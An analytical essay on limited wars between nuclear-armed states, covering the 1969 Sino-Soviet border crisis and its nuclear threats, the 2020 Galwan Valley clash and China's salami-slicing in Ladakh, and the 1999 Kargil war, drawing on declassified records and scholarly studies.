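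Over lunch in Washington on 18 August, five days after the Xinjiang ambush, Boris Davydov asked William Stearman of the State Department what the United States would do if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear installations. Davydov was officially a Soviet diplomat, but Burr (2001) identifies him as a KGB officer. Stearman answered that he could not predict the American response, but that Washington would be very concerned and would want to stay out. Burr published the record of the conversation in *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict, 1969*, a collection of declassified documents for the National Security Archive. He notes that American officials had raised a similar idea with Moscow in the early 1960s, without success.

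US officials disagreed about what the Soviet question meant. Secretary of State William Rogers told President Nixon on 10 September that it was probably a curiosity, and put the chance of a Soviet strike at less than even. Kissinger disagreed, writing in the margin of a memo that the Soviets "would not ask such questions lightly." In late August, American intelligence had detected that the Soviet air force in the Far East had stopped flying, which can signal a coming attack.

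On 27 August the director of the CIA, Richard Helms, told reporters that the Soviet Union had been sounding out Eastern European governments about a strike on China. He did not mention that it had also sounded out the United States.

### The airport meeting and the October alert

By then China was preparing for war. An order dated 27 August set up a group under Zhou to plan how to evacuate cities and disperse industry, and another the next day mobilized the border provinces. City dwellers dug air-raid shelters.

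In early September Kosygin went to Hanoi for the funeral of the Vietnamese leader Ho Chi Minh and asked his hosts to pass on to the Chinese a proposal to meet. Mao agreed after several days, and Zhou received Kosygin at Beijing airport on 11 September. Chinese leaders feared that his plane would be full of commandos, a trick the Soviets had used in Prague the year before, so they put troops around the airport.

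Zhou asked about the rumours of a Soviet attack on China's nuclear bases. He said the Soviets must know how limited China's nuclear capability was, and that China was occupied with problems at home and did not want a war. But he warned that if Moscow destroyed the bases, China would consider itself at war and fight to the end. A week later he wrote to Kosygin to confirm what he took to be a mutual promise that neither side's forces, including nuclear forces, would attack the other.

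The meeting made Mao and his defence minister, Lin Biao, more afraid. Members of the Politburo read the minutes and noticed that Kosygin had never explicitly ruled out a nuclear strike. On 16 September a London newspaper carried an article by Victor Louis, a Soviet journalist with KGB connections, who wrote that Soviet rockets were aimed at China's nuclear facilities and that the world would learn of an attack only afterwards. China carried out nuclear tests on 23 and 29 September but said very little about them. Gerson takes this as a sign that China did not want to provoke Moscow.

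Lin expected an attack on 1 October, China's national holiday, and had aircraft dispersed and runways blocked. When nothing happened, the leaders expected the attack around 20 October instead, when the two governments had agreed to begin border talks. They worried that the Soviet delegation's plane might be carrying nuclear weapons. Mao left for Wuhan and Lin for Suzhou. On 18 October, without asking Mao first, Lin ordered the armed forces to prepare for a surprise attack. His order included instructions for the Second Artillery, which controlled China's nuclear missiles, to prepare for launch.

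Lin Biao's order put China's nuclear forces on full alert, the only time this is known to have happened. It even covered the DF-3, a missile not yet in service. One of Lin's aides pointed out that a single mistaken launch could start a world war, and Lin insisted that any launch would need Mao's approval. The Soviet plane landed without incident, and talks began on 20 October.

Moscow almost certainly had not meant to cause this much fear. If it had detected China's preparations and read them as the start of an attack, it would have had a reason to strike first. Brinkmanship theory describes this kind of risk, but here it arose because China could not tell whether Moscow was bluffing or planning to attack, and neither government was creating it deliberately as a bargaining tactic.

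### Did the nuclear threats work?

Gerson calls 1969 a rare case of successful nuclear compellence. China ignored or put off Soviet proposals from March to August, then agreed to meet in September, once it believed the threats. He thinks China changed its mind because it learned that Moscow had consulted foreign governments, which a state would hardly do if it were bluffing. Helms's remarks matter a great deal in this account because they showed that Washington took the danger seriously. The CIA also concluded at the time that the threats had led China to agree to talks.

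Helms's remarks probably came too late to prompt the first Chinese order for war preparations, which is dated 27 August. Beijing was twelve hours ahead of Washington, so unless Helms spoke in the morning, it was already 28 August in China, and American newspapers did not print the story until that day. The order was more likely a response to the soundings themselves and to the Xinjiang ambush two weeks earlier, which had surprised Mao. A Chinese statement of 26 June had cited an American press report of the soundings, so China already knew something about them.

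If so, the effect of the nuclear threats is hard to separate from the effect of 38 soldiers' deaths. Gerson himself lists the continuing border fighting as one of two reasons why China came to believe the threats. The ambush resembles the limited conventional coercion described in *Threading the Needle*. The article predicts that opportunities for such coercion will be rare, and China's weak arsenal made this case easier than most.

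China was also never completely opposed to talks. Mao told Zhou on 22 March to prepare for negotiations at once, long before anyone in Beijing took the nuclear threats seriously. In May China agreed to revive a joint commission on river navigation and offered border talks on its own conditions. Soviet pressure seems to have changed the timing and conditions of the talks. Gerson mentions no Soviet admission about unequal treaties before the October talks, so China appears to have dropped its demand for one.

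More general research on nuclear threats is divided. *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* argues that they are poor tools of compellence. It holds that a threat is more likely to work if the challenger could credibly seize what is in dispute, and if carrying out the threat would do little harm to the challenger's own interests. Neither condition held in 1969. The Soviets had already fought for the island without securing it, and a nuclear strike on China would have done enormous harm to Soviet interests. The theory correctly predicts that Moscow would not get the island, but it has more trouble explaining why China agreed to negotiate.

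In *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, which includes 1969 as a case study, Glaser argues that the balance of nuclear forces does not predict who will win when a state knowingly enters a nuclear crisis, because that state has already taken the other side's arsenal into account. The balance should matter when the threat comes as a surprise, since the target has made no such allowance. If Gerson is right that China gave no thought to nuclear weapons before 2 March, 1969 looks like a case of surprise, and the vast Soviet advantage should have helped Moscow.

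I think the Soviet threats worked, but only for a small demand. China agreed to talks, which it had been half willing to do anyway. It then complained that it was negotiating under the threat of the Soviet atomic bomb, and the talks went on for two decades without China giving up its claim to the island.

### What Moscow gained and what it did not

The Soviet Union got the talks it wanted, and the serious fighting stopped. The Hoover Institution concludes that neither side was meaningfully better off than before the clashes. The Soviet Union may even have been worse off.

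China kept control of Zhenbao Island, and the border agreement it signed with the Soviet Union in May 1991 followed the main channel, which put the island on the Chinese side. Soviet negotiators had accepted this line in 1964. The dispute over the islands near Khabarovsk, which had held up the earlier treaty, lasted until 2004, when Russia and China divided the islands.

Moscow also did not disarm China or noticeably slow its nuclear programme. The second of China's September tests was thermonuclear, and by the mid-1970s its arsenal had grown to well over a hundred warheads.

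Meanwhile the border became far more expensive to defend. By Goldstein's figures, the Soviet Union added 18 to 20 divisions in the Far East between 1969 and 1972, while China added two near the border. The Soviet Union also built a second railway across eastern Siberia, more than 3,800 kilometres long, because the existing line ran too close to China. The crisis helped push China toward the United States. Nixon and Kissinger were already interested in better relations, and Chinese leaders, who had spent October waiting for a nuclear attack, had a new reason to consider them.

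### Why the Soviet Union did not go further

Moscow had several stronger options. It could have put a larger force on the island and tried to hold it, carried out more raids like the one in Xinjiang, or attacked China's nuclear sites with conventional or nuclear weapons. The CIA thought a conventional air strike on the nuclear sites would be the most attractive military option, though still risky.

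Nobody has shown that Soviet leaders came close to ordering a strike, so it is unclear how much restraint there is to explain. The Hoover Institution says that Moscow was seriously considering a nuclear attack. Gerson finds no evidence of this and thinks the threats were meant to bring about negotiations. The main testimony that Soviet leaders seriously debated an attack comes from Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet official at the United Nations who later defected. He wrote in his memoir that the defence minister, Andrei Grechko, wanted to use multi-megaton weapons to end the Chinese threat for good. Another senior officer, Nikolai Ogarkov, argued that a massive attack would mean world war and that a few bombs would not defeat a country of China's size. In *Risking Nuclear Escalation*, a monograph written at the US Army's School of Advanced Military Studies, Major Zachary Morris expects military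 leaders to press for escalation in nuclear confrontations. Shevchenko's account of Grechko fits that expectation, but his account of Ogarkov does not.

Fear of a long land war is the best-supported explanation for Soviet restraint. Zhou threatened Kosygin with such a war, and Chinese statements repeatedly mentioned the country's 700 million people. Shevchenko wrote that the Politburo was terrified of a mass Chinese invasion, which could have cut the Trans-Siberian Railway and reached Vladivostok and Khabarovsk. The military intelligence officers whom Goldstein interviewed also remembered feeling outnumbered, and the build-up that followed suggests that Soviet leaders believed the threat was real.

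Shevchenko's account is hard to rely on, though. Burr calls his memoir controversial, and in September 1969 Shevchenko told an American diplomat that Moscow would be willing to use large nuclear weapons against China. He may have been repeating the official threat while privately knowing it was false, or he may have embellished the story later.

China's own nuclear weapons probably did less to restrain Moscow. Soviet specialists did not expect them to survive a first strike, and China's leaders had so little confidence in them that they relied on their army to deter a nuclear attack. The chance that one or two missiles might survive must have had some deterrent effect, and American analysts listed it among the reasons for Moscow to hold back. But they also listed the danger of a protracted war, which would have remained even if a strike had destroyed every Chinese nuclear weapon. The arsenal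 also gave Moscow nuclear sites it could threaten to strike.

Washington did little to restrain Moscow before the crisis eased. Stearman told Davydov that the United States would want to keep out. An interagency study recommended neutrality, and William Hyland, one of Kissinger's staff, wrote that a limited Sino-Soviet war would be "by no means a disaster" for the United States. Kissinger wanted to discourage an attack, but he did not ask Nixon for permission to have diplomats deplore the idea until 29 September, after Kosygin had met Zhou and proposed a date for talks. A Chinese magazine claimed in 2010 that the United States had threatened nuclear strikes on more than 130 Soviet targets if Moscow attacked. Gerson finds nothing in the American archives to support this. Even without an American threat, Soviet leaders may still have worried that an attack would drive China and the United States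 together.

Moscow also had little to gain from a larger war. It had been willing to give up Zhenbao in 1964, and a successful strike on China's nuclear sites would only have delayed a programme that China could rebuild. In the risk model, even a modest risk of a long or nuclear war outweighed such a small gain.

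## The Galwan Valley clash of 2020

In the spring of 2020 China, the stronger state overall, moved first by sending troops into disputed ground in Ladakh, the high, dry region at the western end of its border with India. On 15 June the two armies fought hand to hand there. Kapur's argument about weak states that provoke strong ones does not cover this case, because here a strong state pressed a nuclear-armed neighbour by taking small pieces of land.

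### A border without an agreed line

The Line of Actual Control separates Indian-held from Chinese-held territory for about 3,500 kilometres. It grew out of the positions the two armies held after their 1962 war, and the two governments have never agreed on where it runs. In *India’s Pangong Pickle*, published in War on the Rocks, Christopher Clary and Vipin Narang call the name a misnomer in Ladakh because the two sides don't agree on a line or on who controls which territory.

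The two armies patrol but do not occupy strips of land between their regular positions. *Hustling in the Himalayas* (Tellis 2020), published shortly before the clash, reports that Chinese patrols often went deep into these strips, while Indian patrols rarely reached the limits of India's own claims. The two governments promised long ago to exchange maps of the positions they hold, but China has not done so. Tellis thinks this is because accepting a map showing Indian positions would weaken China's claim to that land.

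From 1993 the two governments tried to make the patrols safer without settling where the line ran. That year they promised to respect the line and not to threaten or use force. In 1996 they added military rules in a second agreement. The relevant clause of Article VI, quoted by Firstpost, begins "Neither side shall open fire" and also bans blasting and hunting with guns or explosives within two kilometres of the line. A 2005 protocol required patrols that met by chance to stop, return to their bases and use no force in the meantime.

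Nobody died in fighting on the border between 1975 and 2020, but confrontations became more common despite the agreements. Rajesh Basrur's *China-India* (2020), a commentary from the Singapore research school RSIS, cites a count of two incidents in 2003–05 and 16 in 2012–14. The most serious confrontation came in 2017 at Doklam, near Bhutan, where Indian troops blocked a Chinese road for more than two months until the Chinese backed down. China then stationed a much larger force just behind the site.

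### From the spring deployments to the first shots

India's defence minister told parliament that China had been massing troops and weapons opposite Ladakh since April or May 2020 and had tried several times to cross the Line of Actual Control (Singh 2021, *Raksha Mantri Shri Rajnath Singh's statement in Rajya Sabha*). Annual summer exercises in Tibet let China divert troops to the border without attracting much attention. Fist fights broke out at two places in early May. By the end of the month, Chinese forces had moved into disputed ground at Pangong Lake, Hot Springs, the Galwan Valley and the Depsang Plains, spread over roughly 200 kilometres.

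Earlier stand-offs had each involved a single place, but in 2020 Chinese troops moved forward in several places at once. Tellis infers from the number of moves that senior leaders had planned them, as do Clary and Narang. Tellis describes battalion-sized forces, many with heavy weapons, camped one to ten kilometres beyond where Chinese troops usually operated. Some of the new positions overlooked the road that supplies India's northernmost base, at Daulat Beg Oldi.

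Local commanders agreed to disengage on 6 June, but they apparently still disagreed about a Chinese post near Patrol Point 14, at a bend in the Galwan River. On 15 June Indian troops tried to remove it. The two sides fought with stones and nail-studded clubs, and 20 Indians died, including their commanding officer, Colonel Santosh Babu. Liu, in the South China Morning Post, reports that 76 Indians were injured. China said nothing about its losses until February 2021, when it acknowledged four dead. Press reports and unnamed officials have given higher, unconfirmed figures of up to about 40.

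The Chinese foreign ministry said that the whole valley was on China's side of the line and that Indian troops had crossed it and attacked. India's defence minister told parliament in September that the Chinese troops' violence was "in complete violation of all mutually agreed norms", The Wire reported. India also dropped its restrictions on the use of firearms and gave its commanders freedom to act in "extraordinary situations".

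In late August Indian troops surprised the Chinese by occupying empty heights in the Kailash range, south of Pangong Lake. The heights gave the Indians better views and lines of fire. On 7 September soldiers fired warning shots nearby, the first shots on the border since 1975. Nobody was hit, and each government accused the other of firing.

### Withdrawals, buffer zones and the border in 2026

The two armies pulled back in stages over the next four years. At most sites they left a buffer zone that neither side patrols.

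| Place | Troops pulled back | Patrolling afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Galwan Valley | July 2020 | Buffer zone |
| Pangong Lake | February 2021 | Buffer zone on the north bank; India left the Kailash heights |
| Gogra and Hot Springs | August 2021 and September 2022 | Buffer zones |
| Depsang and Demchok | October 2024 | Both sides regained access to patrol points |

Under the Pangong agreement, Chinese troops moved back east of a spur called Finger 8, and Indian troops returned to their base near Finger 3. Both sides stopped patrolling the buffer zone in between, where Indian patrols had previously gone as far as Finger 8.

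Depsang and Demchok were the last two places to be settled, under an agreement that Modi and Xi endorsed at a meeting in Russia in October 2024. India declared the issues of 2020 resolved. Tarapore (2025), in *The Long Shadow of the Ladakh Crisis*, noted that the older buffer zones seemed likely to stay and that nobody had said whether or when the extra troops would go home.

India's Defence Ministry reported a significant reduction in Chinese troops during 2025, according to Pasricha (2026), in *India says China has scaled back troop numbers along their border*. The ministry still counted ten brigade-sized Chinese forces along the line and ten in training areas. It called India's own deployment "robust" but gave no troop figures for it.

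Boundary talks have made less progress. The Pioneer's *India-China* (2026), an editorial on the 25th round in August 2026, noted that the two sides had dropped the phrase "early harvest", their name for quick agreements on parts of the line. In September, Xi visited New Delhi for the first time in seven years.

The friction has moved east to Arunachal Pradesh, an Indian state that China claims. Patrols reportedly met near Taksing in late July 2026, and Chinese soldiers reportedly returned in early August and pitched tents. India's defence establishment called this unverified. *India-China Military Talks Focus On Arunachal Tensions* (Bhattacharjya, 2026) reports that in October a senior paramilitary official confirmed that there had been many face-offs. Generals from the two armies held nearly ten days of talks that ended in November, and one of Bhattacharjya's sources said that de-escalation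 was visible on the ground.

### Taking land in small pieces

In strategy, a fait accompli is the seizure of land before the other side can react, and salami-slicing is a series of small seizures of this kind. Salami-slicing suits a state that is stronger but afraid of a large war. Each piece is too small for the defender to fight a war over, and once the attacker has dug in, the defender has to choose between escalating and giving way. Boehlefeld adds in *Sticks and Stones* that the attacker's nuclear weapons protect what it has taken, because a large counter-attack would bring both sides closer to nuclear war.

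Clary and Narang wrote that India had three poor options in June 2020: attack the new Chinese positions, take land elsewhere to trade, or accept the loss. They thought taking land elsewhere would be hard because China was now expecting it. They cited a study by Dan Altman to show how often land grabs last. In 47 of the 59 cases where the attacker still held the land when the dispute ended, it kept it throughout the next ten years.

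Two months after the Galwan clash, India took the Kailash heights to trade in negotiations, and holding them helped it get the Pangong agreement. China eventually left the forward positions it had taken in 2020. But India gave up the heights in return for a withdrawal at Pangong alone, and the dispute at Depsang and Demchok lasted another three and a half years.

Tellis estimated that by early June Chinese troops had occupied 40 to 60 square kilometres of land that India claimed, while Force's *Why nuclear deterrence failed in Ladakh* uses a reported figure of 1,000 square kilometres. The larger figure probably includes land, mainly at Depsang, where Chinese troops were blocking Indian patrols but had not occupied the whole area. Even 1,000 square kilometres is less than 3 percent of the area of Aksai Chin, the plateau of about 38,000 square kilometres that China holds and India claims.

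Patrol access changed more lastingly than possession of land. In a paper for a police conference in January 2023, a senior police officer in Ladakh wrote that India had lost its presence at 26 of 65 patrol points. The 2024 agreement restored some of that access. The buffer zones also restrict Chinese patrols, but Indian critics complain that the zones are mostly on land India used to patrol. If so, India gave up access it had had for much longer than the few months or years China had held the ground it left.

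China has never explained what it wanted, so it is hard to say whether it succeeded. Clary and Narang list several possible motives, including stopping Indian road-building, answering India's decision in 2019 to govern Ladakh directly from New Delhi, and taking advantage of the pandemic. India built roads faster afterwards, so China failed if it meant to stop them. It partly succeeded if its aim was to keep Indian patrols further from its own positions.

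Salami-slicing also gets harder with repetition. In December 2022 Chinese troops tried to push forward at Yangtse, in the eastern sector, but Indian troops arrived quickly enough to stop them. Tarapore thinks the Indians had early warning, probably from the United States. The risk of nuclear war also accumulates. If each small seizure carried a one-in-a-thousand chance of it, twenty would together carry a risk of about 2 percent. A government that considers each seizure separately will therefore underestimate the danger of the series.

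### What China paid

The clash probably hurt China most by changing India's policy. India froze most diplomatic contact, tightened its rules on Chinese investment and, within two weeks of the fight, banned nearly 60 Chinese apps, including TikTok. It also moved closer to the United States. In February 2024 India's defence secretary admitted in a closed meeting that India had depended on American intelligence during the crisis. Australia joined the naval exercises that India holds with the United States and Japan.

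Some of this would have happened anyway. Clary and Narang noted that India was already drawing closer to its partners in the Quad (Australia, Japan and the United States). But *After the Border Clash, Will China-India Competition Go Nuclear?* (Dalton, Zhao and Gupta, 2020) reports that Chinese experts worry much more about India's ties with Washington than about India's own weapons. China had therefore encouraged the closer ties between India and the United States that it most wanted to avoid.

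Both countries sent tens of thousands of soldiers to the border and built roads and airfields to support them. India reassigned one of its three strike corps, the formations it keeps for attacking Pakistan, to face China. India's deployment also helped China, because India paid for it partly with money from the navy. Tarapore finds that India approved no major new naval programme after 2020, which will make it harder for India to compete with the Chinese fleet in the Indian Ocean.

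The economic cost to China was small. Trade between the two countries reached record levels during the crisis. In testimony to a US congressional commission, Lalwani (2026) put India's trade deficit with China at more than $100 billion. He adds that China has used its control of critical goods and minerals to coerce India. India depended too heavily on Chinese supplies to put pressure on China through trade.

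China gained a few buffer zones but lost a fair amount in return. There is no good evidence that its real aim was to keep India's military occupied on land, though the outcome would look better for China if it was.

### What China left undone

China used very little of its military power, never going beyond the first of the four levels of force in the earlier calculation. It could have cut the road to Daulat Beg Oldi, attacked the Indian troops on the Kailash heights, or opened a second front in Arunachal Pradesh. It could also have fired conventional missiles at Indian air bases. *At a Crossroads?* (Carnegie Endowment, 2020) cites reports that Chinese strategists may have considered such strikes for the opening of a war.

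It is uncertain whether these would have worked, because China had stronger conventional forces overall but, according to the Carnegie paper, neither side had a clear advantage at the border. India may have had more troops near some of the disputed places, while China could reinforce faster. According to a War on the Rocks article on the border balance, Indian planners thought China could send several divisions to the line within days. The article also notes that Chinese soldiers would be better acclimatized at the start of a war, but that the height of the Tibetan plateau makes an intense air campaign harder.

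China also had little reason to commit much of its army and missile stock to a larger war over a few valleys in the Himalayas. It regards the United States as its primary rival and plans its forces accordingly, and a larger war would have drawn forces away from that priority.

### Did nuclear weapons keep the fight small?

Basrur argues that trade gave China and India a reason for restraint, but that nuclear weapons gave them the strongest one. In Basrur's version of the stability–instability paradox, hostile nuclear powers avoid major conventional war as well as nuclear war, and fight only in smaller ways. Boehlefeld similarly attributes some of the caution of nuclear states to the fear that a limited war will escalate. On this view, neither government needed to mention its arsenal, because both knew a large war could turn nuclear. Gupta calls the two arsenals "an unspoken factor" in the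 dispute.

Neither government made an open nuclear threat, but there were a few hints. Chinese media reported that H-6 bombers, some of which can carry nuclear weapons, had gone to a "plateau region" for training. India deployed its only nuclear-armed submarine to "send out a message" to China, according to the Stimson Center. ThePrint attributes the lack of open threats to the two countries' similar doctrines. Both promise no first use and see nuclear weapons as protection against nuclear blackmail rather than as a tool for border crises.

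The other view is that the arsenals mattered little because more ordinary factors were enough to keep the fighting small. *Tension High, Altitude Higher* (Milliff 2020), written a week before the clash, describes how logistics and the effects of altitude on soldiers constrain fighting in the area. The Chinese experts the Carnegie Endowment paper draws on also thought the terrain would prevent a fast, large-scale war. Neither country could quickly overwhelm the other, so neither would face pressure to use nuclear weapons. The land at stake was also small and nearly empty.

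These interviews show that Chinese experts gave India's arsenal very little thought. "India is not on the radar screen," one said. That counts against the idea that Indian nuclear weapons restrained China, although only a dozen people were interviewed, in 2019, before the clash. As Gupta points out, the experts also said that nuclear weapons stabilize relations with India, which does not fit easily with their claim that India's weapons do not matter to China.

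Nuclear deterrence seems to explain little of why the soldiers fought with clubs instead of guns. China and India banned gunfire near the line in 1996, two years before India's nuclear tests, and India's foreign ministry cited the agreements of 1996 and 2005 to explain why its soldiers had not fired. Soviet and Chinese guards had also fought with fists and clubs on the Ussuri, when China had almost no usable nuclear weapons. Border troops who meet often and do not want a war seem to settle into this kind of fighting.

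The 1996 rule cannot explain why the fighting did not escalate after June. India had loosened its rules on firearms, soldiers fired warning shots in September, and large forces faced each other at close range through the winter. The terrain, the small stakes, the nuclear arsenals or all three may have restrained both sides instead.

Indian critics draw a harsher conclusion. Force argues that India's deterrent failed, because China took land from a nuclear-armed state as if its weapons did not exist. But Shivshankar Menon, a former Indian national security adviser, wrote in 2021 that nobody had credibly threatened India with nuclear weapons since 1998, and that the arsenal had therefore worked. Menon's standard fits India's doctrine better, because a country with a no-first-use policy cannot expect its nuclear weapons to protect every patrol point. Pakistan has no such policy, so an opponent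 has to be more careful about taking its land.

In theory, the no-first-use promises should have left China freer to use its conventional superiority. If the promises were believable and only nuclear weapons were holding China back, it should have pressed much harder than it did. Either China doubted that India would keep its promise in a serious defeat, or limits other than nuclear weapons stopped it first. The second explanation is more likely for 2020, because China stopped far short of anything that could have threatened India's survival.

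The nuclear danger would have been greater in a larger war. The Carnegie paper warns that India might mistake a conventional attack on its Ambala air base for an attack on its nuclear forces, and that China might do the same if its missile sites near Korla were hit. India's strikes on Pakistani air bases raised that danger in 2025. The fight over a post on the Galwan River did not, but Chinese strikes on Indian air bases would have raised it from the first day.

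## The Kargil war of 1999

In early May 1999 India discovered that Pakistani troops had dug in on mountain ridges on the Indian side of the Line of Control. Both countries had tested nuclear weapons a year before. India spent more than two months retaking the ridges with infantry, artillery and aircraft, but Prime Minister Atal Bihari Vajpayee ordered Indian forces not to cross the line. The main limit was therefore on where India could fight, rather than on weapons as at Galwan.

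### The intrusion

The ridges near the town of Kargil are roughly 4,300 to 5,500 metres high and overlook the highway from Srinagar to Leh, which supplies Indian troops in Ladakh and on the disputed Siachen glacier. The Indian army vacated its most exposed posts on these ridges every winter. Lambeth (2012), in *Airpower at 18,000’*, thinks Pakistan most likely wanted to block the highway and make Kashmir an international issue again.

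The Kargil Review Committee, which the Indian government appointed after the war to explain the surprise, partly reconstructed the operation from captured diaries and intercepted messages. Pakistani officers began crossing on reconnaissance in late January or early February. They set up bases just over the line in February, waited out heavy snow in March and moved forward in April, when most of the men joined them. During these preparations, on 21 February, Vajpayee signed a declaration of peaceful intent in Lahore with Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif.

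Indian sources put the force at 1,500 to 2,000 men, with four or five times as many helping to supply it. At least 18 artillery batteries supported the force, mostly from Pakistan's side. Most of the soldiers came from the Northern Light Infantry, which was formally paramilitary. Its battalions served in regular army brigades, however, so Kargil counts as a direct clash. Many of the men wore civilian clothes to pass as Kashmiri militants, and Pakistan broadcast fake militant radio traffic for Indian listeners to intercept.

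The plan was apparently for the intruders to stay hidden until late May, then reveal a new line before the Zojila pass opened and Indian patrols resumed, but shepherds spotted them on 3 May.

### What Pakistan expected nuclear weapons to do

The intrusion made little military sense on its own. Many forward positions had food for only two or three days, and former Indian army chiefs told the committee that Pakistan could not have sustained an operation of this size there. The committee inferred that Pakistan's generals expected to be under attack for only a few days before other governments imposed a ceasefire that left Pakistan holding the heights. In recorded conversations, the army chief, Pervez Musharraf, and his chief of general staff, Mohammed Aziz, spoke of early international intervention, which supports this inference.

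Pakistan's planners seem to have expected that nuclear weapons would deter India from using its larger army against Pakistan itself, and would frighten foreign governments into stopping the fighting quickly. On 12 April, with his troops already over the Line of Control, Musharraf said in a speech that the chance of a large conventional war with India was virtually zero but that proxy wars were very likely.

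These expectations conflict. Pakistan needed India to hold back, but other governments would intervene quickly only if they thought India might escalate.

The evidence for this nuclear reasoning is indirect. The committee relied largely on Pakistani speeches and writings, and it was an Indian body judging an opponent's motives. Several Pakistani writers date the plan to the 1980s, and by some accounts preparations began in 1997. If so, the tests of May 1998 did not prompt the operation, though an untested nuclear capability might have. *Limited Conflicts Under the Nuclear Umbrella* (Tellis, Fair and Medby, 2001) lists several other likely motives, including revenge for defeat in 1971, India's occupation of the Siachen glacier and a wish to revive a flagging insurgency in Kashmir.

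Many Pakistanis believed that their bomb had already deterred India three times. Successive Indian army chiefs told the committee that India's restraint in the 1990s was due not to nuclear weapons but to commitments in Sri Lanka, Punjab, the north-east and Kashmir, and to cuts in the defence budget. Generals have some incentive to deny that an enemy deterred them, but if they were right, India held back because its army was overstretched, and Pakistan mistook this for deterrence.

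The committee calls Kargil a typical case of salami-slicing. The weaker state, Pakistan, did the slicing, unlike in Ladakh, where it was the stronger state, China. Pakistan relied on nuclear cover to make up for its smaller army, as Kapur's argument would predict.

### India's counter-attack

Indian commanders were slow to grasp what they faced. The army promised in its reports to clear the intruders within 48 hours, and as late as 19 May the general commanding in Kashmir expected to defeat them locally. Reinforcements still arrived quickly. Two battalions fresh from Siachen, and so used to the altitude, had reached the Batalik area by 9 May, and two extra brigades had arrived by 24 May.

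The army wanted armed helicopters from the second week of May. The air force chief, Anil Tipnis, objected that they would be easy targets for shoulder-fired missiles. He also insisted on political approval for any air attack, because he thought it could set off a major escalation. The cabinet's security committee met on 25 May, and Vajpayee told the air force to start at dawn. When Tipnis asked whether its aircraft could cross the Line of Control (LoC) while attacking targets on the Indian side, Vajpayee answered, "No. No crossing the LoC."

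The air strikes began at 6:30 the next morning. On the second day, one fighter crashed after its engine failed, and a missile brought down another that was searching for the pilot. On the third day, a missile destroyed a helicopter. The air force stopped using armed helicopters and told its pilots to stay 1,800 to 2,400 metres above the ridges, and it lost no more aircraft.

The infantry did the hardest part, climbing towards dug-in positions while more than 300 Indian guns fired over 250,000 rounds to cover them. After more than a week of fighting, Indian soldiers took the Tololing ridge on 13 June. One account cited by Lambeth calls its capture the probable turning point. On 17 June Mirage jets destroyed the intruders' main supply camp at Muntho Dhalo. An Indian officer claimed up to 300 casualties there, but this figure is unconfirmed. On 24 June Mirages hit command bunkers on Tiger Hill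 with the only two laser-guided bombs of the war, and Indian troops retook the hill on 4 July. Air strikes ended on 12 July. By 26 July India had retaken most of the occupied positions, and the remaining Pakistani troops then left.

The Indian army counted 471 killed and 1,060 wounded, though later totals are a little over 500 dead. Pakistani losses are much less certain. Indian sources claimed more than 700 killed, while Pakistan's army, which had long played down its role, listed about 450 names on its website in 2010. A speaker in Brookings' *20 years after Kargil* (2019) mentioned the bodies of around 145 Pakistani soldiers on the Indian side. That number would leave out men who died behind the line or whose comrades carried them back.

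### The price of staying on one side

The order not to cross the line made flying harder. Nothing on the ground marked the line, and pilots often need to attack across a valley to hit a target on a steep slope, which could take them over it. Jaswant Singh, then India's foreign minister, recalled that aircraft could approach only from the east or the west, along two very narrow corridors.

A greater disadvantage for India was that Pakistan's rear bases were safe. The town of Skardu, about 175 kilometres from Kargil on the Pakistani side, had everything needed to supply the intruders and support their guns. Lambeth argues that India could have bombed these bases, cut the intruders off and spared its infantry the heavy losses of frontal attacks. His study draws heavily on Indian air force officers, who had reason to think well of air power. But the committee's finding that the intruders had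 two or three days' rations supports his argument, since a blockade would have affected them almost at once.

Nobody can say how many Indian soldiers died because of the order not to cross the Line of Control. Some of the air force's problems had nothing to do with the line. Unguided bombs tended to overshoot in the thin air, and the Mirages were not ready for precision attacks until 12 June. Some army commanders described close air support in the first three weeks as "near negligible", but crossing the line for better approach routes would not have made a camouflaged trench easy to see from a fast jet. India also partly made up for not bombing Skardu by hitting supply camps and tracks on its own side. In radio messages intercepted in the last days of the war, Pakistani troops reported severe shortages of food, water and ammunition.

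Crossing the Line of Control would also have led to deaths. Pakistan's air force stayed out of the war, and its F-16s generally kept 15 to 30 kilometres behind the line. Lambeth thinks the main reason may have been Vajpayee's order not to cross it. Pakistan's cover story probably helped too, because the air force could hardly defend troops whom the army had disowned. If Indian aircraft had bombed Skardu, Pakistani pilots could have defended their own territory without contradicting that story.

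The order was also not absolute. Tipnis said seven years later that he had authorized his escort pilots to chase attacking Pakistani fighters back across the line. A single dogfight could therefore have taken the air war into Pakistani airspace without a new cabinet decision.

### What restraint gained abroad

Within two days of the first strikes, American officials were rejecting Pakistan's claim that India had attacked across the Line of Control. In June the G8, the group of leading industrial powers, blamed "armed intruders" for the fighting and called for the line to be restored. Russia openly backed India. Pakistan's foreign minister and then Sharif went to Beijing for help, but China told them to be patient and settle the matter peacefully. Tellis and colleagues found that Pakistani commentators were shocked by how isolated their country was.

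Lambeth points out that India also gained time by keeping the fighting on its own territory, because other governments then had no compelling reason to impose the quick ceasefire Pakistan was counting on. A retired Indian general thought Pakistan's planners had not looked beyond the first week or ten days. India needed 18 days from the first air strike just to take Tololing.

India also won support abroad for reasons other than its restraint. The committee says that there was some early support for a ceasefire, but that governments called for a Pakistani withdrawal after India took Tololing and showed that it meant to clear every position. Pakistan had also become much less valuable as an ally. The Belfer Center's *Diplomatic Fiasco* notes that Pakistan could expect sympathy from Washington during the Cold War, when India was friendly to Moscow, but that by 1999 worries about terrorism and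 the spread of nuclear weapons mattered more. Russia may have had its own war in Chechnya in mind. Even so, it is hard to imagine the G8 demanding respect for the line if Indian troops had also been across it.

Restraint also made the war longer, which left more time for the kind of accident Schram worries about. According to Indian press reports in 2017, an Indian jet came within moments of bombing a place where Sharif and Musharraf were visiting troops on 24 June 1999.

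### Preparing for a wider war

While fighting at Kargil, India also prepared to fight elsewhere. Its northern command put all of Jammu and Kashmir on alert on 12 May. Lambeth reports that India eventually mobilized about 200,000 troops, many times the number of intruders. The army chief, Ved Malik, persuaded ministers to deploy air and naval forces along the entire western border. The air force flew patrols far from Kargil and held some Mirages back in case the war spread. Air Marshal Vinod Patney, who ran the air campaign, said his command was ready for a "full-fledged war" days before the first strike.

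These moves could have served either to attack Pakistan or to deter it from widening the war first. The committee says the army's alert was meant to deter Pakistani escalation. Patney worried that every Pakistani soldier he killed made a wider war more likely. But the deployment also put the army in a good position to attack, so Pakistan had to consider that possibility too.

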